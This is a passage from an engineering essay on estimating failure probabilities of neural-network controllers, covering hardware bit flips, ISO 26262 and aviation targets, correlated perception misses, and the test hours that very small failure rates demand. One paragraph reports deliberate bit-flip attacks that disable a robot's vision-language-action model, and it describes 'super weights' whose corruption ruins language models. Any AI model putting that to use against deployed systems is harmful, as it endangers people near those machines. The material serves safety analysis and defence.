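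6. Multiply that share by the size of the component and the rate at which its bits flip, then add up the components.

The last step is the formula

*F* = Σ *R* × *S* × *p*,

where *R* is the number of flips per megabit per billion hours, *S* is the size of the component in megabits, and *p* is the harmful share. It is another case of multiplying the rate of an initiating fault by the probability of harm once the fault has occurred.

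Li and colleagues took *R* to be 20.49 flips per megabit per billion hours, extrapolated from measurements on an older generation of chips. The largest buffer in their design holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits, so it has about 125 flips per billion hours. When the chip ran ConvNet, a small network that sorts images into ten classes, 69.7% of these flips changed the top label, causing 87 harmful failures per billion hours. When it ran AlexNet, a larger network with 1,000 classes, 0.16% did, causing 0.2 harmful failures per billion hours.

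| Network | Harmful share, largest buffer | Harmful share, weight buffers | Harmful failures per billion hours, all buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 69.7% | 66.4% | 157 |
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.9% | 2.8 |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.1% | 3.9 |

The ISO 26262 target for grade D is ten failures per billion hours, and Li and colleagues applied it to the whole chip, of which the accelerator is one part. They concluded that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the standard by orders of magnitude. In the table, only ConvNet exceeds the target, at about 16 times the allowed rate. The other three networks stay below it, but each uses 28% to 39% of the whole chip's allowance. The totals also leave out permanent damage and faults in main memory, the central processor and the control logic.

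The share of bit flips that are harmful also depends heavily on the format in which the chip stores numbers. In one experiment on AlexNet, 7.19% of flips were harmful with a format that can hold values up to about two million, and the share was about 240 times lower with a format limited to about 32. The correct values inside these networks cluster around zero, so the harmful flips are mostly those that produce a very large number, which the smaller format cannot hold.

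Most image networks mask the great majority of faults. A later review, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), collected estimates for more than a dozen networks, in which the harmful share ranged from about one fault in 1,000 to one in 60. Two driving networks were at the low end. But the share depends on the network and how it was trained. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* (2025) describes simulations in which the probability of a critical error fell tenfold when the same accelerator ran a different network. It rose more than tenfold when that second network had been trained on a harder set of images. A carmaker that sends out a retrained network could therefore change its cars' rate of harmful hardware failures, even if the hardware stays the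 same.

### Language models and robots

Large language models have far more bits that can flip. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each take up about 107,000 megabits. At the rate that Li and colleagues used for on-chip buffers, one of those bits would flip every 19 days on average. Main memory has a different rate, so this only illustrates the scale of the problem. Without any protection, the system would stay within ten harmful failures per billion hours only if no more than about one flip in 220,000 were harmful.

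The measured shares are much higher than that. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three language models with up to 8.5 billion weights, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result. Average accuracy on 13 tasks fell by at most about five percentage points. Faults in the last three or four layers did the most damage because few layers remained to dampen them. In tasks with long answers, a corrupted weight did more harm than a single wrong intermediate result because the model reuses the weight for every word.

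A flip can also affect parts of the computation other than the weights. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the instructions of a data-centre graphics processor while it ran six smaller language models. On average, 21.7% of runs with a single random fault were abnormal. Most of these runs crashed, typically because the flip had corrupted a memory address. An analyst who flipped only weights would have missed these crashes.

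For a machine with a safe state, such as standing still, a crash is the easier failure to handle because a separate timer can detect that commands have stopped arriving and switch off the power. The more dangerous failure is a wrong answer with no warning. Chai and colleagues found that the likelihood of these silent errors depended heavily on which bit flipped. They occurred in fewer than 1% of runs when the flip was in a number's low-order bits, but the rate reached about 24% in two model families when it was in the bit that most affects the number's size. In one case, flipping that bit turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

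In a robot, the effect of an error also depends on whether later steps can correct it. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent in the video game Minecraft that uses a language model to plan the task and a smaller network to choose each movement. The study simulated the errors that occur when a battery-powered device runs its chip at low voltage. The success rate collapsed when about two in 100 million bits were wrong in the planner, but only when about one in 10,000 were wrong in the movement network. One bad plan can misdirect hundreds of movements, whereas the next movement can often correct a bad one.

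Unlike particle strikes, low voltage also raises the error rate across the whole chip at once, so an analyst calculating fault probabilities cannot treat the resulting faults as independent or their rate as constant.

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, can tolerate many random bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such model still completed 80% of its simulated tasks after 300 random flips, compared with 88% before. On a real robot arm, a related model succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with random flips and 14 of 20 without them. But three deliberately chosen flips made the first model fail every simulated task. A low failure rate under random faults therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from someone who can choose which bits to corrupt.

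### Single weights that can ruin a model

Deliberate flips do so much damage because a few weights matter far more than the rest. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that some language models contain individual "super weights" whose removal ruins the output. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes a re-test in which setting the reported weights to zero catastrophically degraded all five models. In two other models, removing the largest weights had no effect. So super weights are not easy to find in every model, and an engineer cannot identify them by size alone.

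These experiments set weights to zero instead of flipping single bits, but flipping a high-order bit can change a weight by much more than zeroing it does. If one weight in seven billion is critical, a sample of 3,000 random faults will almost certainly miss it. This matters a great deal for the single-fault criterion, which applies however improbable the fault is, but hardly matters for a probability threshold, because a random flip is just as unlikely to hit that weight.

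Engineers also cannot test the effect of flipping every bit. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights stores them in 112 billion bits, and testing each flip on a single input would take about 355 years at ten runs a second. A designer who has to meet the single-fault criterion must therefore assume that one undetected flip can produce any output. Aviation analysts already make the same assumption about complex chips whose failure modes they cannot list.

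### Defences and how much they catch

Chip designers have three standard ways to catch these faults or limit their effects. One is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual codes correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. Xie and colleagues considered this effective enough to leave memory faults out of their experiments. However, error-correcting memory does not catch errors in calculations, and Huang and colleagues note that some graphics processors and on-chip memories lack full protection.

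In a lockstep processor, two cores carry out the same instructions and a comparator checks that their results match. This catches nearly any fault that affects only one core, regardless of which weight the fault would have corrupted. But lockstep roughly doubles the hardware, which is expensive for a large accelerator. It would also raise many needless alarms, because a network's own layers can erase a fault before it affects the output. Li and colleagues found that this happened to 84% of faults in AlexNet before they reached the last layer.

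Range checks add less overhead. The engineer runs the healthy network on representative inputs, records the smallest and largest values in each layer, and adds a margin of 10%. During operation, any value outside that range counts as a fault. In tests on three networks by Li and colleagues, this caught an average of 92.5% of harmful faults. That average excludes the hardest cases, ConvNet and the two narrowest number formats, in which harmful values tend to fall within the normal range. For one number format, the checks cut the accelerator's rate from 8.55 to 0.35 harmful failures per billion hours. A later version forces values back into the range instead of raising an alarm. In their 2025 review, Li and colleagues report that it made eight networks between 3 and 50 times more resilient.

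Whether 92.5% is good enough depends on how many of the faults the network masks can be counted as safe. If 3% of flips are harmful, as in AlexNet's weight buffers, and range checks catch 92.5% of those, about 0.2% of all flips are harmful and uncaught. That is well within the 1% that ISO 26262 allows for uncaught single faults at grade D, but mostly because the network masks the other 97% of flips, and a retrained network might mask fewer.

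### What a certified chip covers

Manufacturers can already buy processors certified to grade D, the highest grade for cars. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor from Andes Technology that the testing body SGS-TÜV Saar certified in 2025. It has two cores in lockstep and error-correcting memory, but it is a conventional processor, not an AI accelerator. The paper also describes driving computers that combine grade D braking and steering with perception software at grade B, whose hardware target is ten times looser.

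A certified failure rate is most useful if the designer ignores masking. Suppose a chip's protections miss two corruptions per billion hours. If the designer treats each one as harmful, the chip contributes at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ harmful failures per hour, whichever network it runs and whichever weight is hit. The manufacturer can then retrain the network without repeating the calculation. This rate would fit within the car standard's target. The chip would not satisfy the aviation rule on single failures, because one corruption could still cause a catastrophe unless something outside the chip prevented it.

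The certificate also does not cover the computers that trained the network. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected hardware faults while a language model was learning and found that some left lasting changes in its weights. If a manufacturer installed a network altered in this way in every car, all the cars would have the same altered weights, so a random hardware failure in the data centre would become a systematic failure in the cars.

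The certificate also does not cover failures of perception on working equipment. Andreasyan and colleagues explain that these fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448. Fault injection does not count them either, because it compares the network's output under a fault with its output without one. If the fault-free network misses a pedestrian, a faulty run that misses the same pedestrian counts as a success. If a car meets one pedestrian an hour and its network misses one in 10,000, it will miss pedestrians at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour even if the chip never fails. That rate is 10,000 times the hardware target for grade D.

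## Does a learned controller have a probability of failure?

If the criterion is read as applying to the network's outputs, the fault is a wrong output produced while the equipment is working correctly. Its probability depends on which scenes the network gets wrong and how often the machine encounters them.

### The share of inputs a network gets wrong

A trained network that has stopped learning is as deterministic as the program in the tank's controller, and engineers can define its failure probability in the same way. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the definition as

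*P*(failure) = Σ *w*(*x*) × *P*(*x*).

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next input is *x*, and *w*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of inputs the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same formula in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and describe it as an extension of the probability of failure on demand, the measure that IEC 61508 applies to shut-off valves.

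Suppose a car meets pedestrians in three kinds of scene.

| Scene | Share of pedestrians | Share the network misses | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Night, lit street | 19% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Night, unlit road | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All scenes | 100% | | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The car meets one pedestrian in a hundred on unlit roads, where nearly four-fifths of its misses occur. If a nurse who works nights buys the same car, running the same network, and meets 40% of pedestrians in daylight, 50% on lit streets and 10% on unlit roads, the failure probability is 1.05 × 10⁻³, eight times that of the first car.

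The same holds for language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the definition to them. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) found that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resembled the first test and 10% resembled the second, the model would fail about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail about 41%.

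Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the generalization error under zero-one loss. A network's generalization error is its expected loss, or penalty, on new inputs. Under zero-one loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is then each input's penalty multiplied by the input's probability, summed over all inputs, which is the formula above. Pai proves the equality for networks that choose between two answers.

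A developer can therefore estimate the failure probability from the error rate on a set of test images. But the test images must represent the operating conditions in the right proportions, and they often don't. Dong and colleagues note that developers usually collect balanced data so that a network performs well in every category. A test with equal numbers of pedestrians from the three scenes in the table would show an error rate of about 3.4 in 1,000, which is about 26 times the true failure probability for the first car. With other proportions, the test could understate the failure probability.

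Zero-one loss also counts every mistake equally. A developer who wants the probability of a dangerous failure has to decide which mistakes are dangerous and count only those.

### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

Pai works through an example in which a safety assessment sets the limit. A camera on an aircraft films the ground ahead during taxiing, and a neural network looks for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. The system alerts the crew if it confirms a sign. The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, so the assessment classes a missing alert as minor, a grade less severe than major, with a limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to the sign detector. An aircraft meets about two signs per flight, so the detector's limit is 2 in 10,000 per taxi.

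The system does not rely on a single image. It looks at 12 in succession and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

*P* = Σ C(12, *m*) × 0.1^*m* × 0.9^(12 − *m*), for *m* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* images out of 12. This comes to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The budget is exactly used up at a miss rate of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten, a poor record by the standards of safety engineering, seems to be good enough.

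Testers then have to show that the network meets the requirement. Pai asks that the measured error rate lie within 0.012 of the true one, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance that it does not. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed, whatever the distribution of inputs:

*n* ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²).

The answer is 26,393 independent samples.

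### Misses that repeat

The 12 images show the same sign in the same light. The system must detect the sign from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's reaction and the braking take up about 66 of those metres, which leaves little more than a second for all 12 images. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and that the formula's assumption of independence does not hold.

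Pai does not calculate how much this could matter, but an extreme case illustrates it. Suppose the network misses any given sign either in all 12 images or in none. The rule of six out of 12 then does not reduce the number of missed signs, and the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget, even though the network meets the required miss rate.

Much weaker correlation is enough to exceed the budget. Suppose there are a few signs that the network misses in every image, perhaps because they are faded or have a low sun behind them, and its other misses are independent. The following calculation keeps the overall miss rate at 0.1 and varies the share of misses that come from those few signs.

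| Share of misses from signs the network never detects | Probability that the system misses a sign | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.15% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻² | 50 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 500 |

The system reaches its limit when about one sign in 6,700 is one that the network can never detect. The share in the first column has the same role as the beta factor for redundant valves, but with 12 images instead of two channels.

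Real detectors do miss objects several times in a row. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a laser-based detector that missed a car for three time steps before detecting it again, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker is a program that combines detections over time to estimate which objects are present. If it treats misses as independent, with a probability of 5% each, three in a row reduce the estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to about 11%. If it allows for persistent misses, the estimate is still 87.5%. A tracker that treats misses as independent may therefore drop a car still on the road.

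Whether perception errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a way to argue that a car's perception is safe, considers a car that turns left across oncoming traffic and misjudges the position of an approaching vehicle. An analyst can treat errors caused by rain as independent from one image to the next, but errors caused by the other vehicle's shiny surface recur in every image. The analyst therefore needs a separate calculation for each condition.

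Long runs of misses also do the most harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, 14 in a row would have a negligible probability of 10⁻¹⁴. The realistic danger is a car that the detector cannot recognise at all. In simulated driving, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

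One remedy is to account for persistent misses separately. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside part of the allowed risk for situations in which a robot's vision model cannot detect a hazard. For all other situations, it uses a deliberately low detection probability to allow for correlation over time. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to determine how often the model will face hazards it cannot detect.

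### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai responds to the independence problem by assuming independence only to set the requirements, and by requiring engineers to verify the finished system with realistic, correlated images. Pai adds that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. In this view, requirements derived from random misses meet the budget by construction.

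The reply works for the budget but not for the miss rate. If testers run the whole system past real signs and show that it misses fewer than 2 in 10,000, they need no assumption about correlation, because the test includes whatever correlation there is. But a network can meet the miss-rate requirement of 0.1 and still miss 500 times as many signs as the budget allows, so that requirement guarantees the budget only if the misses are close to independent. The fact that random misses lie between two extremes does not help, because correlated misses lie between them too.

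The sample size has the same weakness, because Hoeffding's inequality needs independent samples and 12 images of one sign may contain little more information than one image. If they contain no more, testers would need 26,393 separate approaches to a sign just to check the miss rate. They would learn more by recording each approach in full and counting how many signs the system fails to confirm. Over 26,393 approaches, a system exactly at its budget would fail to confirm about five signs.

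A better choice of trial is one approach to one sign, just as Ladkin's trial for the reactor shutdown device covered a whole demand. Developers can still use the miss rate per image as a design target.

### The objection that software does not fail at random

Some safety engineers object to the whole approach. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods such as FMEA suit random hardware failures, whereas software failures are systematic. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and says that trying to do so does not help engineers find the design flaws that cause failures. Khlaaf expects machine learning to have the same problems and worse.

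Littlewood and others argued that the randomness in ordinary software failures comes from the inputs, and the same reply can be made to the claim of infeasibility. Pai's formula is well defined for any fixed network under any fixed operating conditions, so in that sense a learned controller does have a probability of failure.

Khlaaf's point about design flaws is stronger. Suppose one network misses every pedestrian in a wheelchair, and one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair. Another misses one pedestrian in 10,000 with no pattern that anyone can find. The average failure probability is 10⁻⁴ for both, so it does not show that the first network has a flaw that developers could describe and fix, or that all the danger from that flaw falls on people in wheelchairs.

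Zhao, who defends failure probabilities for software, accepts that finding faults and estimating such a probability are different tasks. Testers look for faults in difficult and suspicious cases but need typical ones to estimate reliability. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products shows that the number of faults found can be a poor guide to the failure rate. About a third of the faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

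A rare fault may still be worth finding in machines that can kill. A fault that occurs once every 5,000 years in a single car would occur about 200 times a year in a fleet of a million cars.

The usual alternative to a failure probability is disciplined development, which aviation relies on for its software. Khlaaf does not think this transfers easily to learned models. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as static analysis and formal verification, do not apply or have no mature equivalent. Khlaaf recommends defining precisely where and for what a system may be used, then ranking each hazard by its severity and probability, but leaves open how to determine those probabilities. The objection therefore shows that a failure probability is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary.

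### Estimating the number from operating conditions

Dong and colleagues show what it takes to calculate a failure probability in practice. They first demonstrate their method on a network that sorts points on a square into classes:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often a point will fall in each cell, by smoothing a sample of data from use.
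3. Feed the network random points from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's share by its frequency and add up the results.

With 62,500 cells, the network's average error per cell was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by frequency raised this to 0.49%, because the network made most of its errors near the boundary between classes, where points were also most common. Its error rate on an ordinary test set had been 1.8%. The network's error rate therefore depended on which points the analyst counted and how they were weighted.

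The method also gives an upper confidence limit, which was 0.4899% for an estimate of 0.4891%. That precision depends on several assumptions. The sample must represent the operating conditions, which Dong and colleagues say may not be true in practice, and the errors in the cells' estimates must be independent, which they call hard to justify.

Many cells contain no labelled data, and the method assumes that the network's own majority answer in each of them is correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records almost no errors there, so the design flaws that worry Khlaaf would count as good performance. Dong and colleagues recognise that the assumption is a strong one where such cells exist, and suggest paying people to label more cells.

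Images make this harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, Dong and colleagues compressed each image from nearly 200,000 numbers to eight and tested only a sample of cells. They also built a fault tree that shows how a misclassified object can lead to the loss of a safe distance. The fault tree connects the network's failure probability to a hazard, as Pai's budget does for the aircraft.

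Another approach is to describe the operating conditions with a few physical quantities instead of pixels. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a simulator to test a network that finds runways during landing, varying only the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. It assumes that the angles cluster around three degrees and that shorter distances are more likely, and suggests that historical flight data could improve these assumptions. Two quantities are much easier to cover than 200,000, but the result doesn't account for fog or worn runway markings unless someone adds them.

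For agents, even the list of inputs is hard to write. A language model may handle a request correctly in one wording and fail when the same request is worded differently. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An analyst who tests a single version of "run the cleaning cycle" therefore learns little about how a factory agent will respond to the versions that operators type. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assesses each agent in a group separately for each kind of task. It also treats the frequency of each kind as uncertain, which reflects the analyst's limited knowledge better than a single guess when few records of use exist.

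Most of these methods assume that trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens when an assessor doubts this. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If the assessor is certain that the monitor's decisions are independent, each decision without a failure raises confidence that the monitor's failure probability is below one in 100. With any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first, then falls toward zero as failure-free decisions accumulate. A very long run without failures could mean that the monitor is reliable, or that the car has driven only in easy conditions.

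### When outputs change the next input

The definition treats operating conditions as external to the controller. That is reasonable for a shut-off valve, which does not affect when the pressure next rises. But a controller that steers a car affects what its camera records a moment later.

Suppose a network that keeps a vehicle in its lane makes an error on one image in 1,000 when the vehicle is centred, but on one in ten when it is off-centre, because few training images show that view. Each error leaves the vehicle off-centre for the next image, and each correct output brings it back. Over a long drive, the network gets about 1.1 images in 1,000 wrong, hardly more than in a test on centred images. But three errors in a row are about 8,000 times as frequent as they would be if errors were independent at the same overall rate. If three in a row take the vehicle out of its lane, the error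 rate per image is a poor measure of safety.

An analyst can address this by modelling the whole loop. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) measures how often a vision network confuses one situation with another, then uses those rates in a probabilistic model to calculate how likely the whole system is to do something unsafe. In its case study, run-time checks on the network reduced that probability, and the system rarely had to abort. Such a model needs error rates for every situation the system can get into, including unusual ones caused by its own mistakes.

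Feedback also makes failures harder to count. If a car's monitor brakes and no collision follows, nobody knows whether there would have been one otherwise. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation, and that the answer depends on the simulator. Some of the entries in a record of successes and failures are therefore estimates.

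### When conditions or the network change

Operating conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the controller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of change, which affect the formula in different ways:

- In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each stays the same, as when a network trained on daytime images has to work at night.
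- In a label shift, some classes of object become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before.
- In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. A new traffic rule might give an old sign a new meaning.

Covariate and label shifts change *P*(*x*), the frequency of each input. A concept shift changes *w*(*x*), so an output that was correct before the shift becomes an error. In the pedestrian example, if winter raises the share of pedestrians on unlit roads from 1% to 2%, the failure probability rises by almost 80%. An inspection of the car would not reveal this increase, because no part has worn out.

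Pai recognises this problem and would limit a claim to the period over which engineers expect the inputs to stay stable. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the frequencies during operation and adding a detector for sudden changes. Both measures help with gradual or common changes. If a change affects only rare, dangerous inputs, too few of them may occur for a monitor to detect the change before somebody gets hurt.

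Retraining a network produces a different function, which may get different inputs wrong even if its average accuracy has improved. Earlier failure records may therefore no longer apply, whereas a valve's records still apply when a plant replaces it with another of the same model. Zhao extends this point to changes in a language-model service's system prompt, its filters and the documents the model can retrieve. An operator could invalidate earlier evidence by editing a paragraph of instructions.

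Some evidence can carry over if the old and new networks mostly agree. On an input the old network got right, the new one can be wrong only if its output differs. Its failure probability is therefore at most the old one plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree, provided the operating conditions have not changed. Developers can measure that share without knowing the correct answers. But if the old network missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and the new one disagrees with it on one in 1,000, the new network could miss up to 11 in 10,000. To carry over a failure probability of one in a billion, developers would have to show that the networks disagree on no more than about one input in a billion, which is as hard to demonstrate as the original figure.

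## How much evidence would show a probability this small?

The simplest way to find out how often a controller fails is to run it and count the failures. Even a test with no failures is evidence of a tiny failure rate only if the test is very long.

### Testing without a failure

Under the constant-rate model that engineers use for valves, a controller with a failure rate of *p* per hour runs for *n* hours without failing with probability e^(−*pn*). The tester wants a test so long that a controller with a failure rate of *p* or worse would probably have failed during it. For 95% confidence, such a controller may have at most a 5% chance of passing:

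e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

For a limit of one in a billion per hour, the test takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would need about 340 years. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would accumulate 3 billion hours in about eight years, if no single event could stop many of them at once.

| Limit | Value | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence |
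|---|---|---|
| Main software protection system at Sizewell B | 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4, rare demands | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Nuclear weapons, abnormal environments | 10⁻⁶ per accident | 3 million accidents |
| ISO 26262, grade D hardware | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |
| Aviation, catastrophic conditions | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

A laboratory can gather the evidence in the first two rows. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this, so a maker who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

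The amount of evidence in the last row can't be gathered before a machine enters service. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for an even stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear in a test of one copy and 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten copies.

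### One failure, or one update

If a failure occurs during the test, the tester can still establish the same bound by testing for longer. After one failure, the relevant probability is that of seeing at most one, which is e^(−*pn*) × (1 + *pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 4.7. The required test time therefore rises from 3 billion hours with no failures to 4.7 billion with one, 6.3 billion with two and 17 billion with ten.

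Those figures apply only if the developer leaves the controller unchanged. Usually the developer fixes the fault, which produces a different program with no record of its own. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. To be confident that the new version is even as good as the old one, the tester has to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

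An update has the same effect on the count. Suppose a developer sends a new network to a fleet of robots every month and wants to show that each version meets the aviation threshold before the next one replaces it. The fleet would need to accumulate 3 billion hours a month, which would take about 4.1 million robots running day and night. Showing that the old network's record applies to the new one would be just as hard for a limit this low.

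### Can debugging or faster tests shorten the wait?

Finding and fixing faults makes programs more reliable, and statisticians have models that extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment. One failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their limit once programmers had removed 23 faults. But the last fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

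Testing reveals frequent faults early and rare ones late. Littlewood and Strigini's figures from a command and control system show diminishing returns from testing. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time the program could then run without failing, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the new average. Developers who retrain a network on the cases it got wrong can expect much the same, since they see the common mistakes first.

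Testing faster than real time helps if the controller makes few decisions. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would take only 1.3 years to test to their limit if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought this was of little use because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check each answer.

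Cheap computing has made it somewhat more practical to gather this much evidence. Suppose a factory agent makes one decision an hour and needs ten seconds to make it. Ten thousand copies running in parallel could make 3 billion simulated decisions in 35 days. If none was unsafe, and the simulated situations matched the real ones, we could be 95% confident that the agent meets the aviation threshold.

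In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each output was right. An oracle that wrongly flagged one safe decision in a million would raise 3,000 false alarms in the agent's test, and staff would have to investigate each one. If the oracle did not recognise some kind of danger, it would pass every failure of that kind, and the test record would still show no failures.

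They also objected to a common misreading of their earlier paper, that it set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim for software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and they called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

The calculation so far gives the tester's confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. An operator may instead want to know how likely the controller is to run for the next year without failing. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives.

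Let λ be the unknown failure rate. To represent someone who knows nothing about the controller, they treat every value of λ as equally plausible at the start. A controller with rate λ survives a test of *t*₀ hours with probability e^(−λ*t*₀), so a failure-free test makes high rates implausible. The updated belief has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). The probability of surviving a further *t* hours is the average of e^(−λ*t*) over that belief, which comes to

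*P* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, *P* is one half, so a controller that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another thousand. The chance that it will last a million hours is about one in a thousand.

Treating all failure rates as equally plausible is too pessimistic for most real controllers, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic. So they also work backwards from an engineer who has tested a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million, and calculate what the engineer must have believed before the test. In one of their solutions, the engineer must already have given the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and in another a 49.9% chance, so the test added almost nothing to the engineer's confidence.

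Butler and Finelli concluded that industry must either accept weaker requirements or give up on proving them by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini think the requirement can be reasonable even if nobody can confirm it in advance. They cite a calculation that one critical system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so a much looser limit would lead to regular crashes. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in those 30 years, a thirtieth of the hours needed to show that the system met the limit.

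### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of learned controllers in dangerous machines, because US operators must report crashes and one also publishes its mileage. They are usually compared with human drivers, a much easier target than the standards for aircraft. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the aviation threshold.

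In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how many miles a comparison with human drivers would take.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
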